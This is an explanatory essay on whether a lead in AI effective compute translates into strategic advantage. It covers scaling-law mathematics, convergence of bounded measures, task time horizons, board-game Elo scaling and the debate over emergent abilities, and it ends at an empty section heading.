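# Why a lead in effective compute need not bring a proportional strategic advantage

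## Effective compute and what makes a capability decisive

Effective compute is a measure of how much useful computation goes into an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is the product of the arithmetic that a developer's chips perform and the efficiency of the algorithms and data that turn this arithmetic into a working model. Companies, governments and researchers use it to describe how far one AI developer or country is ahead of another. This use has some basis, because for more than a decade models trained with more computation have tended to be better. It is harder to say how much such a lead is worth in a war, a market or a laboratory, because the lead can shrink or grow at each of several steps between the chips and the outcome.

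### Counting a lead

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a company statement relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Suppose a leader has twice as many chips as its follower, and its algorithms are three times as efficient, meaning they need a third of the operations to reach the same performance. Its effective compute is then 2 × 3 = 6 times the follower's, and this ratio is its compute lead. The follower could close the gap by running six times as many chips as it has now with its current algorithms. If it copied the leader's algorithms instead, the lead would fall to twofold.

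The idea predates the current race. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared the number of operations used to train 2018 models with the number needed to reach the same performance by scaling up 2012 models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines effective compute more generally as the amount of extra training compute that would be needed to match a given performance if algorithms had not improved. The figure therefore always depends on which performance measure is used. The same two developers' effective compute might differ sixfold when measured by text prediction but only twofold when measured by equation solving.

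*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 2.8 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares this with two later estimates, of about three and about four times a year. At those rates, the leader's threefold edge in algorithms amounts to about a year of work. All three estimates predate the faster progress of 2026.

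A single multiplier is a simplification, though, because some methods help large models far more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a design that saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. The effect seems to be large in practice. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the innovations tested gave small gains that were the same at every scale. Together these gains came to less than tenfold, or roughly a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. A review published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, adds that the largest advances also needed a lot of compute to develop and check. Chips and algorithms are therefore not independent. A follower with few chips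 may gain little from copying the leader's methods, and the leader is better placed to find the next ones.

### Training, running and experimenting

Developers use compute to train models, to run finished models for users (inference), and to run experiments that test new methods. The final training run, which produces the released model, takes a small part of the budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on final training runs. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Epoch AI finds that other developers also spend more on research and experiments than on final runs. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on inference in 2024 at $1.8 billion.

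The split matters because a lead can be large in one use of compute and absent in another. A follower with a sixth of the leader's chips could use almost all of them for one training run and match the leader's latest model, but it would have few left to run copies of the model or test ideas for its successor. Epoch AI also points out that a follower who learns what worked at the frontier can skip much of the exploration and reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

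The supply of researchers also limits how much compute for experiments can help. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) says that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is useful only when researchers have experiments worth running. In the model Tadepalli borrows to express this, six times the research compute with the same staff makes software progress about 2.2 times as fast.

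For inference, counting operations can instead understate growth in capacity. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

National totals don't show how much compute any one developer has. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. No single developer controls either country's share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

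Even so, compute is valuable as a measure because outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic gave this as a reason for tracking how it divides its own compute.

### Loss, benchmarks and the logarithmic scale

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats this stage as the source of the intelligence that later techniques harness. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is easier to picture. A perplexity of four means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain,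 2026) explains that OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training.

Loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In this stage, which follows pretraining, developers reward the model for good answers and teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Loss is also hard to compare between developers, because they split text into units differently and train on different data.

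Benchmarks come closer to what people want from a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed method of scoring, such as a few hundred mathematics problems scored by the percentage solved. Different benchmarks can rank the same models differently. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on an index that combines many benchmarks, and it led in mathematics, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that it did not lead in software engineering. A one-point gain also does not always represent the same gain in capability. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, whereas no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. A model that scores ten points more than its rival is better at the test, but the ten points alone do not show how much better it is at anything else.

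Graphs of AI progress usually plot these measures against compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. One reason is that the quantities span a wide range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that within ten years algorithms became more than 10,000 times as efficient while raw training compute grew ten-million-fold. On an ordinary axis, everything before the last year or two would be too close to zero to read. The other reason is that performance tends to improve each time compute is multiplied, while adding a fixed amount soon makes little difference.

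A sixfold lead also looks small on this scale. It is less than one factor of ten, while the decade's growth came to more than eleven factors of ten. At that average pace, sixfold growth took about eight months.

### From compute to advantage

Four steps connect a compute lead to an advantage over a rival. More effective compute lowers loss, and lower loss raises success at tasks. Success at tasks then has to become usable output, such as software that people install or a drug that passes its trials. Finally, that output has to improve the leader's position relative to the rival. At each step, the gap between leader and follower can shrink, grow or change abruptly.

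Each additional unit of compute usually reduces loss by less than the one before. But small differences in loss may produce large differences in task success, especially on tasks with many steps where one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets 99% of steps right will finish a hundred-step task 37% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that gets 98% right. Success can also rise with hardly any change in loss. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) attributes almost all the progress between them to post-training and to models that reason before they answer.

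Output depends on much besides the model, including people to review code or run trials and enough chips to serve customers. A follower with an equally good model but a tenth of the leader's inference capacity gets less work out of it.

The last link, to strategic advantage, is the least smooth because it depends on the rival's position. Ten times as much output may bring no advantage if the rival can already defend itself, while a small lead may be decisive if only the first to arrive benefits. Who holds the capability also matters. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, observes that AI systems could together outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, if many different parties controlled the copies. Most technologies have spread among many parties in this way, without giving any one of them a strategic advantage.

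### What "decisive" means

The usual term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a lead in technology and other things large enough for "complete world domination". Bostrom argues that whether a lead is decisive depends on the speed of progress. Leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next, which is seldom enough to dominate anyone. If progress accelerates sharply, however, the same few months can mean a vast difference in capability. A three-month lead makes the leader about 19% more capable if capability doubles every year, but about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

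AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to KatjaGrace's post, doubted that this would happen. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the method is overwhelmingly better. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One commenter objected that a project need not outcompete the whole economy, since overpowering the world's armies might be enough. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold jump would leave such a team smaller than the world's militaries.

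The budgets in that exchange are out of date. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and by the same rough calculation a developer of that size would need a jump of about 200-fold. That is still a large jump, so Christiano's general point about diffusion still holds. Christiano agreed that a very fast and unexpected change in capability could be decisive, but the two sides disagreed about how likely such a change is.

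World domination is a very high bar. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that it is higher than the power to destroy. The bar also depends on the era, since a technology that could have enabled someone to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing now. Most practical questions concern the lower bar of a decisive capability, meaning an ability that lets its holder prevail over a rival who lacks it.

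In war, a decisive capability would be one that can disarm or coerce an opponent who cannot counter it, and it only has to last as long as the fighting does. In the economy, being richer or more productive is decisive only if the lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up, which the think tank RAND calls a decisive economic advantage. In research, rivals can read published results, so a discovery is decisive if its finder can keep it secret and use it, or if it speeds up the finder's next discoveries by more than the rival can match.

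A large compute lead does not necessarily bring dominance, because the advantage depends on what the extra compute enables models to do. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* likens compute to oil and steel because it is scarce, concentrated and useful to both armies and industry. The comparison convincingly explains why developers pay so much for chips, but it does not establish how much advantage a given compute ratio brings. Seven times the compute gives little advantage on a task that both sides' models already do perfectly, or on one that neither side's models can do at all.

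Even a small lead can matter strategically. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and appeared to match the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, many observers concluded that the two countries were converging. *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that models can converge while economic outcomes diverge, because cheaper training does not by itself close a gap in deployment or infrastructure. A narrow gap also matters when only the leader's model has the skill an important task requires. If breaking into a well-defended network takes a certain level of skill, and the leader's model reaches that level four months before the follower's, then for four months only the leader can break in, however close their scores.

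## Mathematical models of how performance depends on compute

Of the four steps from compute to advantage, researchers understand the first one best. As effective compute grows, pretraining loss falls along a power law: multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the loss that can still be removed. In symbols:

L = A·C^(−α) + L0

Here L is the loss and C is effective training compute. L0 is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because nobody could predict every next word of a text with certainty. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

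*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7, values that come from earlier experiments on language models. With these values, every tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss. That lowers the loss by 0.26 starting from 10^20 FLOP, but by only 0.06 starting from 10^24 FLOP, where less reducible loss remains. The benefit of a fixed-ratio compute lead shrinks in the same way. A threefold lead always gives the leader 16% less reducible loss than the follower, a difference of 0.13 when the follower has 10^20 FLOP and 0.03 when it has 10^24.

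### Why the gap in loss grows and then shrinks

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader with a follower who never raises its budget. Both start by spending $1,000 on a training run, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The follower goes on spending $1,000, while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which add a factor of 2.8. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. L0 is the same for both and cancels out, so the loss gap after t years is:

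gap = A·(3.9^t·C0)^(−α) − A·(14^t·C0)^(−α)

C0 is the compute that both start with. The formula gives these values:

| Years since budgets were equal | Leader's compute lead | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70-fold | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion-fold | 0.01 |

At first both have the same reducible loss and the leader sheds it almost twice as fast, so the gap opens. But the leader soon has less left to shed. Once its reducible loss is down to 52% of the follower's, the two losses fall at the same speed and the gap is at its widest. If a and b are the yearly growth factors of the follower's and the leader's effective compute, this happens after

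t = ln(ln b / ln a) / (α·ln(b/a))

years, which is about 3.3 with the numbers above. The starting budget does not affect the result, but the exponent does. An older estimate of α, 0.057, moves the peak to about ten years. Faster shared progress brings it forward: if algorithms improved tenfold a year for everyone, the gap would peak after two years.

A follower with a frozen budget is an extreme case. If both sides raised their spending at the same rate, the compute lead would stay constant and the loss gap would shrink from the start. Most real rivals fall between these cases.

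The gap closes even faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they drew on. A tenfold fall in price lets a user run a model ten times as large, and training a model of that size properly takes about a hundred times the compute. A user with a fixed budget can therefore soon afford to run the best existing model.

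How much a given loss gap matters is less clear. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. At the widest gap in the table, the observer would need about 13 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). After twenty years the models are much more alike, but the observer would still need only about 220 tokens, which is less than a page.

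### Measures with and without a ceiling

Loss converges because it has a floor. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper from the same group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ask which other measures of performance behave this way. They take any measure P that rises smoothly with compute, or at least never falls, and let two developers' compute grow exponentially at different rates. The measure is "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes, whatever the growth rates and the starting point:

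P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0, for all b > a > 1

If the gap does not vanish, the measure is "mighty".

The first theorem is that every bounded measure, meaning one with a maximum, is meek. On a test scored out of 100, for example, the leader gets close to the maximum first and can then gain little more. The follower's compute grows more slowly than the leader's but still without limit, so its score climbs towards the same maximum.

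A measure without a ceiling can also be meek, but only if it grows extremely slowly. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, for measures with reasonably regular growth, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. When two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the logarithms rise along straight lines with different slopes, and the ratio between them settles at a constant. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, so a measure that grows like log log C leaves a permanent gap of fixed size. If the measure grows more slowly, the gap closes.

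Almost nothing of practical interest grows as slowly as log log C, which rises only from 3.83 to 4.09 when compute increases a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP. The practical question is therefore whether a measure has a ceiling.

| Measure | How it grows with compute | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct on a fixed test | Approaches a ceiling | Vanishes |
| A measure that follows log log C | Almost imperceptibly | Stays constant |
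| Number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9%, and so on) | In proportion to log C | Widens by the same amount each year |
| Length of task completed at a set success rate | As a power of C | Widens exponentially |

Several of these measures can describe the same skill. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same coding model. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so in the long run this engineer will notice little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest job the model can finish with tolerable reliability, and will always notice the difference.

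Reducing a model's error rate takes a disproportionate increase in compute. Suppose a model must produce T tokens in a row to answer a question, and each token is right with probability e^(−L), where L now stands for reducible loss alone. The whole answer is right with probability e^(−LT), so when errors are rare the error rate is roughly L × T. Halving the error rate then requires halving L. Because L falls only as C^(−α), this takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, or about 90 times if α = 0.155. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability, a tenfold cut in errors, would take nearly three million times the compute.

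Under this model, a developer with ten times its rival's effective compute would still make 70% as many mistakes, so even a large compute lead appears to bring little advantage. Whether the remaining mistakes matter depends on how many steps a task has.

### From error rate to length of task

If a model makes an error at each step with probability ε, and one error ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives the longest task that the model can complete at that rate:

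n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

The approximation holds because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. For a success rate q of 50%, −ln(q) is 0.69, so a model that errs on 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If each step would take a person about the same time, the horizon can also be expressed as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate.

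The formula comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, in which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. To measure performance on long tasks directly, they gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of the matching numbers. The task required only repeated lookup and addition, with no planning or outside knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add the numbers for 2,176 words in one go with a success rate of at least 80%, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, released the same year, managed 432. Under the formula, this fivefold difference corresponds to per-step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%, which would be very hard to tell apart on a short test.

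### A threefold lead, worked through

With α = 0.155, a leader with three times a follower's effective compute has a 16% lower reducible loss. If its error rate per step is also 16% lower, and the follower makes an error on 1% of steps, the leader makes one on 0.84%.

| Steps in the task | Follower succeeds | Leader succeeds | Leader's rate divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 91.9% | 1.02 |
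| 100 | 37% | 43% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.022% | 5 |

The ratio between the two models' success rates keeps growing as tasks get longer, but the difference peaks at about six and a half percentage points, for tasks of just over 100 steps, and is tiny for very short and very long ones. On 1,000-step tasks the leader is five times as likely to succeed, yet neither model is usable. Gundlach and colleagues found a related pattern when they modelled tasks that need several correct benchmark answers in a row. The more answers a task needed, the longer the leader kept its advantage.

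Now suppose that a buyer will use a model for 100-step tasks only if it succeeds at least 40% of the time. The leader's model succeeds 43% of the time and the follower's 37%, so the leader gets all the work. Performing these tasks is then a threshold capability, one whose value comes almost wholly from reaching a fixed level. The small difference between the models is decisive only because the requirement falls between their success rates. If the requirement were 30%, which both models meet, or 50%, which neither meets, the same threefold lead would give the leader no advantage.

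The lead also does not stay decisive for long. The follower needs about 1.8 times its present effective compute to reach 40%. Better chips and algorithms increase effective compute 3.9-fold a year even for a developer with a fixed budget, so this takes about five months.

Repeated attempts can close the gap sooner. If it is easy to check whether an attempt worked, the follower can try twice, which raises its chance of at least one success to 60%. It can then meet the requirement by using more inference compute. On 1,000-step tasks, an even chance of one success takes about 16,000 attempts for the follower and 3,200 for the leader. Trying again doesn't help when a failed attempt can't be undone, as when a failed break-in alerts the defender.

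### Positional advantage

Sometimes a model's value depends only on being ahead of a rival, whatever the size of the gap, which is called positional advantage. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores best. They note that their theorems don't cover such cases, because the reward depends on several developers' performance at once. Even on a measure where developers' performance converges, the leader is still slightly ahead at any given moment, and that small lead is enough if the higher score always wins.

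Luck plays a part in most contests, so the better side wins only some of the time. Board games can be used to measure how often. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. Jones points out that a player with twice the compute also wins two times in three in a very simple game, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins.

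A side with a threefold lead in compute wins three times in four in this simple game, and about four times in five on the slope that Jones measured. Neumann and Gros (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength. When Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength rises as a power of compute, and a given compute ratio gives the same odds at every scale. The side with a threefold lead would therefore keep winning the same share of games as both sides grow, even if its lead reduced loss by less and less.

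Jones's results show two limits on this advantage. It ends when both sides play perfectly, which on the largest board took less than three hours of training on one consumer graphics card. A player with less training can also catch up by using more compute during play. A tenfold increase in training compute had about the same effect as a fifteenfold increase in compute during play, so a player with a third of its opponent's training compute could match it by using three to four times as much compute on each move.

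How much extra compute helps also varies between games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained models on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and compared the models' scores on identical levels as though the models had played each other. A tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, about half as much as in Hex. At that rate, a model with three times as much compute as another would win about 65% of comparisons. In both games, the largest runs used 100 times the compute of any run used to fit the trend and finished about 80 points below the prediction, so the returns may already be diminishing. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law holds for all such environments.

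The length of the contest also matters. In the example of the 100-step tasks, if the leader and follower each attempt one task and only one of them succeeds, the one that succeeds is the leader 57% of the time. If each attempts a hundred tasks and the higher total wins, the leader wins about 80% of the time, and over a thousand tasks it almost always wins. A market in which buyers compare thousands of results can therefore reward a small edge much more reliably than a single confrontation does.

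The advantage also depends on the opponent. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a better chess program brings no further advantage against people, though it still helps against other programs.

### Errors are not independent

The calculations for long tasks assume that a model is equally likely to fail at every step and never corrects itself. If that were true, a model's horizon at 80% success would be about a third of its horizon at 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that it was about a fifth.

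*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by METR, the evaluation group that ran those tests, gives more direct evidence that a model's errors are not independent. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. If its errors were independent, its results would have been mixed on nearly every task. For many tasks, then, a compute lead would determine whether a model can do them at all, and a follower would gain nothing by retrying the ones its model cannot do.

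The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a constant failure rate as the simplest account of METR's data, but he withdrew the idea in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve showed that failures become rarer the further a model gets into a task. The curve's parameter k equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is lower when the rate declines. It was about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. A likely reason for the decline is that a model that has got through the first hour of a task has probably been given one it can do.

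This shrinks the leader's advantage in the threefold-lead example. If the follower still succeeds on 37% of 100-step tasks, the leader's horizon is still 19% longer, and k is 0.6, then the leader succeeds on just over 40% of those tasks instead of 43%, which barely meets the buyer's requirement. On 1,000-step tasks, the leader is only one and a half times as likely to succeed as the follower, compared with five times under a constant error rate, so most of the effect of long tasks came from assuming that the error rate was constant.

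Experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest the opposite. When they planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns, the model made more mistakes of its own. Larger models were just as prone to this as smaller ones. Models that reason before answering were not, and developers now use these models for long tasks, so the effect is probably less of a concern today than it was with older models.

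Nobody has good data on very high reliability. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's results about equally well but give 99% time horizons (the task length at which an AI system succeeds 99% of the time) that differ by a factor of twenty. Much useful work needs that level of reliability, and the mathematical models give little guidance about how much a compute lead helps at that level.

### From loss to errors

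The example also assumed that errors per step fall in proportion to reducible loss. The time horizon should then grow in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.155, but it has grown much faster. A simulation by Fogelson and colleagues uses figures in which time horizons doubled every seven months while the leading developers' effective compute grew about 11.5-fold a year. These figures imply an exponent of about 0.49. With that exponent, a threefold lead in compute would lengthen the horizon by about 70%, rather than 19%, and the leader would succeed on 56% of 100-step tasks if the error rate is the same at every step. Reinforcement learning may explain much of the difference, because it improves models in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

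There is some evidence that the relationship between time horizon and training compute is a power law. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with similar slopes in both families. The line flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this may be because the Llama models all trained on the same text whatever their size, so the ratio of data to model size fell as the models grew. When they adjusted for this, a straight line fitted better. Two families are a small sample, and many of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores.

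### Shared progress and a fixed target

Convergence depends on the follower benefiting from the same advances in chips and algorithms as the leader, but developers keep many of their methods secret. If the leader shared none of its algorithmic gains and the follower had only better chips to rely on, the loss gap would peak after 5.8 years instead of 3.3 and would be 2.7 times as large. Fogelson and colleagues note that bounded measures still eventually converge as long as some progress reaches everyone. They also treat methods that help large models most as a faster growth rate for the leader. Secrecy therefore changes how long a lead lasts, which may be what matters most to a strategist.

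The loss formula also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues argue that models converge because predicting this text takes a limited number of abilities, and models pick up rarer and narrower ones as they grow. They are unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, which have no such fixed target. Developers now rely heavily on both methods, so this is a serious gap in the argument.

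Average loss can also obscure important strengths and weaknesses. Only a few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, so a model can learn to add with hardly any change in its overall loss, though training experiments have given conflicting results on how suddenly such skills appear. An opponent can seek out the situations its rival handles badly, and average loss is then a poor predictor of who wins.

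### How long convergence takes

The theorems describe the distant future, so Fogelson and colleagues simulate the years before it. They model a developer that matched the frontier when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and has kept its spending constant since. It follows the leaders' path at 55% of their speed. With the published constants, its gap to the leaders peaks at 34 percentage points in autumn 2026 on tasks that take a person one hour, and at 47 points around the start of 2028 on four-hour tasks. Both gaps then close, while the gap in time horizon keeps widening. Fogelson and colleagues present these curves as illustrations, not forecasts.

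In the same simulation, the follower's delay grows with every advance. The delay is about 1.6 years for the level the leaders reach two years after GPT-4, and about four years for the level they reach five years after it. A follower can therefore be catching up on every existing task while falling further behind on the newest ones. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a rival's chips delays a capability with a ceiling but can't withhold it permanently. If a dangerous capability does most of its harm once a model crosses a threshold, they expect many developers to cross it eventually.

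All of this assumes that the leader can keep multiplying its spending, which requires revenue to keep pace. A slowdown would limit the gap in time horizon, which depends on how far ahead the leader is in compute. But when Gundlach and colleagues modeled the leader's investment stalling after five years, the gap in loss barely changed, because by then extra compute was lowering the leader's loss very little.

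## Training experiments on whether abilities appear suddenly

In the 100-step task example, a threefold compute lead was decisive only because the buyer's requirement happened to fall between two similar success rates. If models gain some abilities all at once, a lead could be decisive more often, because the leader would have an ability that the follower lacked entirely. Researchers have looked for such jumps by training or testing models that differ mainly in scale.

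### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples is an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did not make the same jump until 10^23 FLOP.

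LaMDA therefore needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 for the same ability, so the threshold depended on how the developers built and trained their models. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which PaLM, a later Google model, did better than chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models that were larger and trained with more compute did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

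Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that most of these jumps come from the scoring. The arithmetic test gives a mark only if the whole answer is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with scale, from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting all five digits right goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a jump on a graph. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers by how many digits were wrong, they saw steady improvement. They also gave the smaller models many more questions, and found that scores that had looked like zero were above chance and rising. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

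Developers can often see a seemingly sudden ability coming by watching scores that give partial credit rise. Those scores don't show how much the ability is worth, because some real tasks are all or nothing, such as finding a decryption key, where one wrong digit makes the key useless. Strict scoring is right for these tasks, and a jump in the strict score means the model can suddenly do more for its owner.

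The reply does affect how long a lead would last. A follower whose model already gets most digits right needs only a modest improvement to cross the threshold too, while a follower whose model lacks a necessary skill may need a much larger one.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, to test models at different points in training. Accuracy rose sharply only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and so did a continuous measure, the probability that the models gave to the correct answer.

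Smooth improvement is not the rule either. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance was noisy, stayed flat, rose and fell, got worse with scale, or jumped. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used a different number of answer choices.

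### How abrupt learning can give a smooth curve

Sudden gains in ability are compatible with a smooth fall in loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how. They assume that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a quantum or doesn't. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the share of predictions that need the k-th quantum is

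p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

With α = 0.4, for example, the hundredth quantum is useful about 630 times less often than the first.

Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on every prediction that needs it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has excess loss only on the predictions that need a later one. Its reducible loss is proportional to the combined share of those predictions, which is approximately proportional to

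∫ k^(−(α+1)) dk, from n to ∞, = n^(−α) / α

The reducible loss therefore falls as a power law in n, even though the model learned each quantum in a single step. If every quantum takes up the same amount of space in the network, n is proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so the reducible loss also falls as a power law in model size. Michaud and colleagues derive a similar law for data by assuming a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum.

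They tested the idea on an artificial task of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. Each puzzle asked whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd or an even number. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly from most to least common, but the average loss followed a smooth power law.

The pattern is less clear in real language. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, the loss on some words dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts. More often, the loss on a word fell at several sizes, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as several quanta helping with the same word. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates the effect of longer training.

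If the theory is even roughly right, a small gap in loss can accompany a large gap in abilities. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size in Pythia. With that exponent, a model ten times the size of its rival has only 17% lower loss but ten times as many quanta, so the rival lacks nine in ten of the larger model's skills. Most of the missing skills would be trivial, such as knowing an obscure fact. But how often a skill helps to predict text has little to do with its value to an army or a laboratory. For example, finding flaws in ciphers is valuable to an army, though it hardly ever helps to predict a web page.

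The theory also suggests that a follower could catch up on one chosen skill by adding many more examples of it to the training data. Without new examples, extra chips help less. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds on the theory, assumes that repeated passes over the same text do not create new rare skills.

### Different results from the same training run

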